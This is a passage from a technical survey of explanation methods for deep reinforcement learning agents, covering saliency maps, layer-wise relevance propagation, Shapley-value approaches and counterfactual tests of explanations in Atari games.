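Either method can give an object a high score because it raises or lowers every Q-value together. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move much worse, so the earlier methods mark it as important. The paper's alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), gives a feature a high score only if removing it affects the chosen action in particular.

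The method first converts the Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum is over all actions b. Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share after the change to the screen. The method then leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining ones before and after the change, and measures how far they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

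K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the Q-values for left, stay and right are (2, 1, 0), so the agent moves left. Masking the ball changes them to (1, 1, 0). The softmax probability of "left" falls from 0.665 to 0.422, so Δp is 0.243. The other two Q-values do not change, so D is 0, K is 1, and the score is 2 × 0.243 / 1.243, or about 0.39.

Masking the score display instead gives (3, 2, 1). Every Q-value has risen by 1, but the shares are unchanged, so Δp and the final score are both 0. The table adds a third case, an enemy on the right whose removal would make "right" the best action:

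| Masked feature | New Q-values | Squared change over all actions | Change in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Score display | (3, 2, 1) | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Enemy | (2, 1, 3) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA is the only one of the three measures that ignores the score display. Its score for the enemy is harder to assess. Puri and colleagues argue that a feature is irrelevant if removing it changes the value of other actions but not the chosen one, and K is meant to reduce the score of such features. In this example, K only lowers the enemy's score from 0.59 to 0.48. It is also doubtful that the enemy should score low, since it is why the agent moved left and not right. For a question about two specific actions, the change in the difference between their Q-values is easier to interpret.

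The softmax also makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were ten times larger, the policy would be the same, but masking the ball would change the Q-values from (20, 10, 0) to (10, 10, 0), and the score would be 0.67 instead of 0.39. When a DQN's action gaps are around 0.04, the softmax gives its best actions nearly equal shares, so a feature that decides between them may produce only a tiny Δp.

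Puri and colleagues tested the method on Stockfish, a Go program and the A3C agents of Greydanus and colleagues, but not on a DQN. They mainly evaluated the maps by comparing them with the pieces that three chess experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. This measures agreement with human reasoning, so a faithful map would score badly if the program found the right move for an unusual reason.

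### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) leaves the screen as it is and divides the output among the pixels. It starts with the Q-value as the "relevance" of the output unit and passes it backwards one layer at a time:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Each unit j distributes its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions qᵢⱼ. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the Q-value.

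Several rules can determine how much of a unit's relevance each input receives. The z⁺ rule counts only positive weights. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf used it with A2C agents in Pong in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024). The αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts the negative shares multiplied by β, where α − β = 1. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that this rule takes into account both the inputs that excited a unit and those that inhibited it. In 2019, Huber, Schiller and André proposed a more selective variant that uses an argmax to pass a unit's relevance only to the input that contributed most.

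Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and its three inputs contributed +2, +4 and −3:

| Rule | Input at +2 | Input at +4 | Input at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ (the same as α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | 8 | −6 |
| Argmax | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 6, so we can't use the total to tell which rule is right. The argmax rule gives a cleaner map because it discards the smaller contributions, even though the network used them too. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both settings of the αβ rule, with a separate rule for the first layer. A published LRP map is hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

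When layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is applied to a DQN, the explanation also depends on the quantity it starts from. If the chosen action's Q-value is 15 and the runner-up's is 14.96, LRP distributes the full 15 among the pixels, and almost all of that reflects the value of the state rather than the choice of action. An interpreter can instead start from the difference between the two Q-values. Each unit in the last hidden layer contributes its activation multiplied by the difference between its weights for the two actions, and LRP can propagate those contributions back to the pixels.

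### What the maps suggested about Breakout and Pinball

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to follow DQNs as they learned Breakout. At successive points in six training runs, they divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average over the whole frame. A value of 1 means the object's pixels were, on average, no more relevant than the frame's pixels overall.

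The ball gained relevance first, then the paddle. Late in training, relevance shifted to the corners of the brick wall, where skilled agents dig a tunnel to the top. Lapuschkin and colleagues take this shift as a sign that the agent was developing a strategy.

When Greydanus and colleagues mapped saliency for an A3C agent playing Breakout, the tunnel appeared in the map of the state value, while the policy map came to highlight the ball and paddle. A DQN's Q-value combines both kinds of information, so high relevance at the corner could mean that the network predicts many points from an open tunnel, whether or not the tunnel affects where the agent aims. A map of the difference between two actions' Q-values would better show what affects the agent's aim.

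In Pinball, after long training, the DQN's maps concentrated on a few pixels at high-scoring switches and showed no relevance on the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined the play at those moments and saw that the agent never used the flippers. It moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. The Atari game allows this much nudging, but a real machine would probably register a tilt and end play on that ball.

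Here the map pointed to the strategy, but the recorded play was stronger evidence of it. In the same study, LRP suggested that an image classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing images. Cutting out the tag weakened the classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the answer to "horse". The comparable test in Pinball would be to erase the flippers and see whether the agent plays the same way.

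Hours of play produce too many maps for a person to read one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis. It computes maps for many inputs and clusters similar ones, leaving only a few groups to inspect. They applied it to Atari games and photographs. Someone still has to work out what the pattern in each cluster means.

### Building a map into the network

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, add a map to the agent itself. Their RS-Rainbow (region-sensitive Rainbow) inserts a small attention module after the convolutional layers of a Rainbow agent. Those layers describe the screen as a 7-by-7 grid with 64 features in each cell. The module gives every cell two importance scores, from two separate score maps, and converts them to weights between 0 and 1. Then it multiplies the features by the weights:

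F = P₁ ⊙ I + P₂ ⊙ I

I is the grid of features, P₁ and P₂ are the two sets of weights, and F is the input to the value and advantage streams. The module learns only from the game's rewards.

Yang and colleagues show what a score map responds to by computing the gradient of its highest-scoring cell with respect to the screen and displaying every pixel where the gradient is not zero. They call this region a gaze. In Enduro, one gaze follows the player's car and the other usually covers the cars ahead. When about 13 cars remain to be passed, the second gaze moves to the counter at the bottom of the screen. After the agent has passed enough cars, both gazes move to the flags that mark success, and the agent stops driving because passing more cars earns nothing. Shortly before the next race, the gaze covers the sky and mountains at dawn, and the agent accelerates. In smog, the gaze moves to the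 empty fields, and the agent sometimes hits other cars.

These observations suggest specific hypotheses. For example, if the dawn sky prompts the agent to accelerate, repainting the sky should delay the acceleration. Without such a test, the maps are weaker evidence than they appear, even though their weights are part of the network's computation. The formula for F is equivalent to (P₁ + P₂) ⊙ I, so the rest of the network receives only the sum of the two maps and cannot process them separately. The cell with the highest score need not contribute most to the Q-value, because its contribution also depends on its features and on the layers above. Other cells with nonzero weights also pass on their features.

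The display is also coarse, because each grid cell depends on a square of up to 36 by 36 pixels, or 18% of the screen, when the network uses filters of 8, 4 and 3 pixels with the usual step sizes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the regions are too large to pick out single objects.

The module did not harm performance. RS-Rainbow scored higher than the paper's reimplementation of Rainbow in seven of eight Atari games and equalled it in Pong. The largest gain, in Space Invaders, is weak evidence that the module helps, because the reimplementation scored only 3,001 there, while the original Rainbow had scored 18,789. RS-Rainbow scored 19,670, about 5% more than the original. As with reward decomposition, the map explains only an agent trained with the module.

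### Randomising the weights

A saliency map may look convincing mainly because it traces the objects on the screen, even if it reveals little about the network. An edge detector, for instance, would outline the ball and paddle without using the agent. One check is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. If it stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned.

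Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this check on DQNs for Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They randomised the output layer first, then one more layer at a time until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original for 1,000 states per game, using three similarity measures.

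Besides SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, they tested three methods from image classification:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small square at a time and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and scores a pixel by the average Q-value when it remains visible.
- LIME divides the screen into irregular segments, deletes various combinations of them, and fits a simple model that estimates the effect of each segment.

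Most of the maps changed substantially. The main exception was the blurring method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious fault, because the output layer turns the hidden activations into Q-values. When Huber and colleagues measured the change in the chosen action's Q-value instead of summing over all actions, the maps depended much more on that layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference.

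The structure of a DQN suggests why. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by Δh, the Q-value of each action a changes by wₐ · Δh, where wₐ is the action's vector of output weights. With many actions, the sum of the squared changes tends to be large whenever Δh is large, even if the weights are random. The map then mostly shows where the blur disturbs the hidden layer, whether or not that affects the chosen action. The check does not refute Greydanus and colleagues' findings, which came from A3C agents with a different output. But the sum over actions is a reason to be careful with the method on a DQN.

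LIME also gave suspicious results on the one measure that compares edges. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME's segments, whose borders stay in the same place whatever the network computes. They also report that in similar checks on image classifiers, some gradient and relevance-propagation methods barely depended on the learned weights, so LRP maps need this check as much as perturbation maps do.

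A diffuse map can result from a badly trained network or from an uninformative saliency method. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the maps of a DQN in the platform game CoinRun stayed broad and often misplaced throughout training, and takes this as evidence that its policy represented the layout poorly. But one of the methods was Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a convolutional layer and produces coarse maps. The agent also earned consistently low rewards, so this single case can't show which cause was responsible.

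### Restoring the marked pixels

A map can pass the randomisation check without marking the pixels behind the decision, because the check only tests whether the map depends on the network's weights. Huber and colleagues therefore ran an insertion test. They covered the whole screen with black or random pixels, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. After each step they ran the DQN and recorded its output for the action it had originally chosen. With a good map, the output should recover quickly, giving a high average across all steps.

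They measured two outputs separately: the Q-value, which mostly reflects the state, and the advantage, which reflects the preference for the action. These are the averages for the Ms. Pacman DQN:

| Map | Q-value, black screen | Q-value, random screen | Advantage, black screen | Advantage, random screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
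| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Pixels in random order | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

On black screens, occlusion ranked the pixels best for the Q-value, and SARFA ranked them best for the advantage. The maps differ in the same way. Huber and colleagues never saw SARFA mark the game score, though the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going but has little bearing on the next move. This matches the value map that Wang and colleagues found in Enduro.

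The choice of perturbation mattered just as much. Changing the squares from black to grey lowered occlusion's score from 3.08 to 0.32 on black screens, worse than a random order, but raised it from 0.54 to 2.98 on random screens. SARFA's advantage scores reversed in a similar way. On random screens in Frostbite and Space Invaders, none of the maps in the main comparison beat a random order for the advantage. In Breakout, the LIME variants did best on most measures, but the results varied most from state to state. A map made with black squares may therefore not describe how the network responds to other changes.

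A high average also does not prove that the marked pixels restore the decision. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the one for the complete screen, so every curve ends at 1. An average of 3.08 is possible only if partly uncovered screens received much higher Q-values than the complete one. These overshoots raise the average, although a faithful recovery would approach 1 and stay there. Huber and colleagues also did not count how often the original action regained the highest Q-value, a simple addition that would measure the decision directly.

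The comparison also favours these methods somewhat, because Huber and colleagues tuned them on the insertion test. They tried 4,918 settings on ten states and kept the best that took at most three seconds per map. For SARFA, their appendix defines K as the divergence D rather than 1/(1 + D), which would give the ball in the earlier example a score of 0. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if their code uses the same formula, they tested a different measure from the one Puri and colleagues proposed.

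### What a map leaves out

Even a saliency map that passed every check would show only where the network is sensitive, not why. In Pong, a bright patch on the ball could mean that the agent moves towards the ball, moves towards the point where the ball will land, or starts a fixed routine when the ball reaches a certain height. These rules would lead to different moves if the ball changed course. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) therefore recommends using saliency maps to suggest explanations, not to establish them.

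Some saliency methods cannot show that a decision depended on something being absent. Puri and colleagues point out that their method only removes information, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered in chess. Similarly, it could not show that an agent in Ms. Pacman entered a corridor because there was no ghost in it. Showing this would require adding a ghost.

Methods that remove features one at a time also miss duplicated information. Suppose a Q-value is high if the network detects either of two nearby pellets. Removing one pellet changes nothing because the other remains, so both get a score of zero. Removing them together would show their effect. LIME and RISE partly avoid this problem by hiding several regions at once, and Shapley values average over combinations of features more systematically.

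Finally, an altered screen may be unlike anything in the agent's training. Normal play produces Ms. Pacman screens with a pellet missing, but not Pong screens without the paddle or frames with one blurred patch. Training never corrected the network's Q-values for such unfamiliar screens. The overshoot in the insertion test suggests how wrong these values can be, and Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the real one. A large change in the Q-value may mean that the missing object was important, or only that the altered screen was strange. An interpreter can reduce this ambiguity by making changes that the game could produce, such as moving the ball to another position it could have reached.

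## Shapley values for input features

Shapley values average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. They therefore give credit to both of two interchangeable pellets, while removing one object at a time would miss their effect because the other pellet remains. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. When they are used to explain a network, the input features are the players and one of the network's outputs is the payoff.

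### A case with two features

Suppose the Q-value for moving left is 0 when neither the ball's position nor the paddle's is known, 2 when only the ball's is known, 1 when only the paddle's is known, and 5 when both are. The ball's position adds 2 if it is revealed first and 5 − 1 = 4 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The paddle's position adds 1 if it is revealed first and 5 − 2 = 3 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 2.

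With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C runs over all sets of features that leave out i, |C| is the number of features in the set, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The factorials count the orders in which the features could arrive, so the formula is the average over all orders.

Removing one feature at a time from the full state would assign 4 to the ball and 3 to the paddle, for a total of 7 when there is only 5 to explain. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the network's output with all features known and its output with none known. In the pellet case, each pellet gets half the credit.

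Shapley proved that this is the only rule with that property and three others. Two features that always make the same difference get the same value, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. The rule is also linear, so if one output is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. These properties don't determine which output to explain, or what it means for a network's input to be "unknown".

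### Which output to explain

As with saliency maps, the answer depends on which Q-value, or which difference between Q-values, one explains. The table adds a second action, staying still, to the example:

| | Q(left) | Q(stay) | Left minus stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball known | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Paddle known | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both known | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the ball | 3 | 3 | 0 |
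| Shapley value of the paddle | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ball contributes the most to the Q-value of the chosen action but nothing to the preference for that action. Shapley values are linear, so anyone who has them for every Q-value can calculate the last column by subtraction.

A third option is to explain the greedy choice itself, with an output of 1 if the agent moves left and 0 if it doesn't. This describes the agent's behaviour directly but hides the size of the action gap, since gaps of 0.04 and 4 both give an output of 1.

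### Action, return and prediction

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue that earlier work failed to distinguish between several questions because it applied a standard Shapley package to whatever the agent produced. Their framework, SVERL, separates a feature's contributions to the agent's choice of action, the return it obtains and the value it predicts. To measure the contribution to return, they hide features from the agent in one state, let it act on the remaining features, restore its full view afterwards and measure the reward it collects.

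One of their gridworlds shows the difference. States 1 and 2 form the bottom row, states 3 and 4 the row above, and the exit lies to the north. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the exit adds 10, and rewards are not discounted. The best move is north everywhere, with a Q-value of 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the row above.

In state 1, the vertical coordinate y contributes −0.5 to the predicted value. With nothing known, the prediction is the average over the four states, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers it to 8, whether or not x is already known. But the agent goes north and collects 8 with or without y, so y contributes 0 to both the action and the return. Someone who ran a Shapley package on the Q-values would see a nonzero contribution from y and could wrongly conclude that the agent uses y to decide where to go.

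In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value prediction is always 0 and every square has a Shapley value of 0. Yet the agent's choice of where to block depends on the opponent's two marks in a row.

A feature's contribution to the action can also differ from its contribution to the return. In one state of another gridworld, x raises the probability of the best move more than y does, but the two contribute equally to the return because knowing x alone also makes the worst move more likely. Contributions can be negative too. In a taxi game, seeing the destination before the passenger is on board lowers the return, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination first.

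Beechey and colleagues computed all these values exactly, for small games and mostly for optimal policies. Their results are good evidence that the three questions have different answers, but not that a trained DQN would show the same pattern. For a DQN, the prediction is the easiest of the three to explain because the network outputs it. Computing a feature's contribution to the return requires continuing the game with features hidden.

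### Filling in the unknown features

A trained DQN needs a complete state as input, so any missing features must be replaced with something. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains why two obvious approaches fail. A placeholder such as zero has no special meaning to a network that was not trained with it. Retraining an agent on fewer features produces a new policy, which may have little in common with the one being explained.

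The remaining options average the output over possible values of the missing features. The marginal method draws those values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features. The conditional method draws them only from states that match the known features.

The marginal and conditional methods give different results when features are correlated, as they usually are in a game. In Breakout, the score on the screen rises as the bricks disappear. The marginal method may combine a score of zero with an almost empty wall, producing a screen unlike those the network was trained on, as saliency methods also can. The conditional method avoids such screens but can give credit to a feature that the network does not use.

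Suppose the output equals X₁, and X₂ is always a copy of X₁. Both are 1 in the current state and 0 on average. With the conditional method, knowing X₂ reveals X₁, so knowing either feature alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. The marginal method gives 1 to X₁ and 0 to X₂, which matches what the function computes.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method. When some features are hidden, their stand-in agent chooses each action with its average probability over the states that match the visible features, weighted by how often the original agent visits them. They prove that no other policy limited to the same features comes closer to the original in mean squared error. But the resulting Shapley values measure what a feature's value reveals about the agent's choice. A faithful explanation must identify which inputs the network uses,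 and the marginal method does this better, even though it creates impossible screens.

The weighting also makes an explanation depend on which states the agent visits. A coordinate can be enough to identify the right move only because the agent never enters the state where that coordinate would be misleading. If further training changed which states the agent visits, the Shapley values could change even in states where its action stayed the same.

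### FastSVERL

The formula requires an output for every subset of features, which means 256 subsets for eight features and about 69 billion for 36. Each output is an average over states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces both calculations with trained networks.

To explain actions, the first network receives a state with a random set of features hidden and learns to predict the probability that the agent assigns to each action in the full state. Several full states can match the same partial state, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting the average probabilities across them, which is the conditional method's output. A second network produces the Shapley values of all the features in one pass. It is trained so that the values of any set of features add up to the change in output when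 that set is revealed, and a final correction spreads any remaining error equally over the features. To explain the return, another network estimates how much reward the agent would collect with given features hidden in a given state.

Beechey and Şimşek tested this on a DQN in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could also compute the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the action probabilities, the returns and the Shapley values of the return. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, which is large for an action probability, so this bound is too loose to justify trusting small differences between features. Errors also build up because each network learns from the previous one's output.

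The amount of training needed grows slowly with the number of features. In versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second needed 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear rise from the smallest version to the largest. The largest has at least 280 billion states. Nobody can compute the exact Shapley values at that size, so these runs show that training converges but don't show whether the explanations are accurate.

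A DQN's replay memory is an obvious source of training data, but most of it comes from earlier policies that visited different states. FastSVERL therefore weights each stored state by

π(s, a) / π_old(s, a)

the final policy's probability of the stored action divided by that of the policy which took it. In the small Mastermind game, the weights reduced the error compared with using the stored states as they were, but fresh play from the final policy still gave better results. One likely reason is that the ratio covers only the action in that state, while the chance of reaching the state depends on all the actions before it. Stored data worked better for estimating returns, where it led to faster learning than newly collected play. This depends on the memory containing enough of the states that an agent with hidden features would reach.

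In the small game, replacing the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state per update halved total training time and matched the accuracy obtained with exact averages. In the same game, Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation alongside a DQN that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error jumped whenever the policy changed sharply. Keeping the error fairly low throughout took 10 or 50 explanation updates per policy update.

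### From Shapley values to a readable policy

A Shapley value explains one decision, so even someone who has read many of them may be unable to predict the agent's next action. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) introduced SILVER in *From Explainability to Interpretability* to turn many such explanations into one rule. SILVER computes a list of Shapley values for each recorded state and groups the lists into as many clusters as there are actions. It then picks states whose lists lie about equally far from two cluster centres and fits a straight-line boundary through those states.

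For a DQN in CartPole, the result was

f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

where x and ẋ are the cart's position and speed, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. The rule pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise, so when the pole leans or swings to the right, the cart follows it. Over ten episodes the rule scored the maximum of 500, as did the rules for a PPO and an A2C agent. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the DQN's rule amounts to pushing in the direction the car is already moving, and it scored slightly worse than the DQN.

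Li and colleagues report that the MountainCar rules for PPO and A2C beat the original agents, but the printed equations can't be right for the standard game. Speeds there never exceed 0.07, so under either equation the car would always push right and therefore never reach the top.

It is also unclear what the Shapley values add. With two actions coded as numbers, a state's Shapley values sum to the code of the chosen action minus a constant. The clusters therefore recover an action that the agent already outputs.

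The method worked less well with more actions, because a state can lie near several clusters at once. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, still choose the boundary states by their Shapley values but label each one with the action the agent would take there. They applied this to DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Ms. Pacman and RoadRunner, after a convolutional network had reduced each screen to 16 numbers. Their method picks one state for every pair of actions, which gives 36 states for the nine actions in Ms. Pacman and 153 for the 18 in RoadRunner. A surrogate fitted to 36 states has about four examples per action, and these cover very little of ordinary play.

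This may help to explain why a model's agreement with the agent did not reliably indicate how well it scored. In RoadRunner, a decision tree fitted to the DQN chose the same action in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the DQN. In Ms. Pacman, a logistic regression fitted to the PPO agent agreed with it 82.9% of the time but scored poorly.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, drop the boundary states. Their surrogates learn from every recorded state and the agent's action there, and Shapley values serve only as commentary on which features matter. This is ordinary imitation of a policy by a simpler model. In CartPole it did about as well as SILVER, which suggests that the Shapley values were not needed to find the rule. The table gives the return of each surrogate as a percentage of the DQN's own:

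| Game | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as quantities, as if action 6 lay halfway between 5 and 7. In Lunar Lander, logistic regression agreed with the DQN in 73.0% of states and earned almost twice its return, whereas the tree agreed in 78.0% and earned less than half the DQN's return. A surrogate that lands much better than the agent does not reproduce the agent's mistakes, which are often what an interpreter most wants to find. The A2C agents in both Atari games took the same action in every state, so their surrogates matched them trivially.

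Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels to make them legible, but measured agreement and return on the full trees, so the good scores don't apply to the trees a reader sees.

Both projects also ran user studies, the first with 30 participants and the second with 50. Participants saw Ms. Pacman states with a decision tree fitted to a PPO agent, and worked out which action the tree would choose. Neither study tested a surrogate for a DQN. The studies recorded accuracy, response times and a trust rating from 1 to 5. Accuracy meant following the tree to the correct leaf, so a perfect score would show that people can read the tree, but not whether the tree describes the agent. The second study seems to have tested the earlier tree, because its four questions use values such as 15,111.683 for feature 12. These fit the scale of the earlier tree, whose first split is at 14,173.283,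 while the newer tree first splits at 0.81 on feature 13.

### What is lost between pixels and features

All of these methods need a short list of features. Lunar Lander supplies eight quantities, such as height and speed, and the results are easy to read. For example, vertical speed had the largest average Shapley value for all three agents. A standard DQN receives only pixels, so for an Atari game somebody has to produce the list of features.

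If people choose the features, the explanation can include only the ones they thought of. A list for Enduro with the road, the cars and the player's position would leave out the dawn sky, which may prompt the agent to accelerate. Averaging over screens that match on the listed features would hide part of the sky's effect and attribute the rest to the listed features that tend to change with it. The Shapley values would still add up correctly, so readers could not detect the omission from them.

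Explaining the original agent requires turning each combination of feature values back into a screen, which takes access to the game or a program that can draw the screen. Training a new agent directly on the features would avoid this step, but the Shapley values would then explain only the new agent.

Letting a network learn the features, as in the Atari studies, avoids relying on human guesses but makes the features hard to interpret. A rule that chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81 is exact, but a reader can't relate it to ghosts or pellets. Qian and Zhao list this as a limitation and suggest that models trained on both images and text could supply meaningful features. Until then, the surrogate explains how 16 numbers lead to an action, but not how the network gets those numbers from the screen.

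A DQN that takes pixels as input can also be explained in terms of named objects, by treating each object on the screen as a player. Eight objects need only 256 runs of the DQN, each with a different set of objects painted over. The agent doesn't have to be changed, but painting over objects again gives it unfamiliar screens.

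## Testing explanations by changing the game

Painting over an object on the screen changes the image but leaves the game state the same. A researcher with access to the game can instead move or remove the object itself, have the game render the new screen, and observe how the agent plays from there.

### From an explanation to a prediction

A test needs an explanation that could turn out to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating the explanation in three parts: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something about them, and this results in a certain behaviour. An example from Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this explanation is right, moving the tunnel to another part of the wall should make the agent aim there instead.

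The procedure is then:

1. Write down what the agent should do in the changed game if the explanation is true, and what it should do if the explanation is false.
2. Change the feature that the explanation names.
3. Keep everything else the same, and start the original game and the changed game from the same point.
4. Compare the agent's actions and rewards in the two games over many runs.
5. As a control, make a change of similar size to something that should not matter.

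With a DQN it is worth saving the Q-values too, since they can change while the behaviour stays the same.

It is hard to change one thing in a game while keeping everything else the same. Atrey and colleagues call a change a distortion if it alters the pixels but not the state of the game, as blurring does. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the relationship under study. For example, mirroring the whole Breakout screen keeps the ball at the same distance from the tunnel. A "fat-hand" change alters other things that matter along with the intended one. Moving the player in a maze, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy, so a change in behaviour could have several causes.

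### How researchers supported their claims

Researchers have tested few of their explanations from saliency maps this way. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence. The untested claims include those about the dawn sky in Enduro and the A3C agent's winning shot in Pong.

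Two of the three tested claims come from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara on making deep Q-networks more interpretable. Their visualisations suggested that an agent in Ms. Pacman was memorising positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and kept to its learned moves. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the left-hand end, which helped it clear a triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed.

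The pellet test is imperfect because an agent could notice the pellet and still decline the detour. But if the state is worth 15 and the detour takes four decisions, the delay reduces that value by about 0.6 at the usual discount factor, while the pellet adds 1. Unless a ghost was near, ignoring the pellet was probably a mistake, which fits the memorisation account.

Other claims are impossible to test as worded. Atrey and colleagues cite Zahavy and colleagues, who wrote that a DQN playing Seaquest noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation would show that a network had not "misunderstood" something. A testable version of the claim is that the DQN responds to divers as it does to enemies. If so, replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place should leave the agent's action unchanged, while replacing the diver with empty water should often change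 the action.

### Moving bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained policy-gradient agents (A2C) using the convolutional architecture of the 2015 DQN. The agents played in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object.

In Breakout, researchers slid the brick wall sideways and expected the saliency to follow the tunnel. The saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which counts against the idea that the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel. However, they measured only saliency, not where the ball went. An agent might aim at tunnels on both sides even if its saliency maps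 look different, so a direct test would count how often the ball enters the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues did measure play in their experiment on the score display. In Amidar, a maze game in which the player must walk along every passage and avoid enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could have been using the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. The table shows how strongly the resulting changes in reward correlated with changes in the score's saliency, which they measured here by removing objects.

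| Displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number | 0.041 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died earlier, yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. The agent could therefore play much worse while its saliency map stayed nearly the same. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the correlations as insignificant, but by their own p-values only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. This hardly affects the conclusion, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

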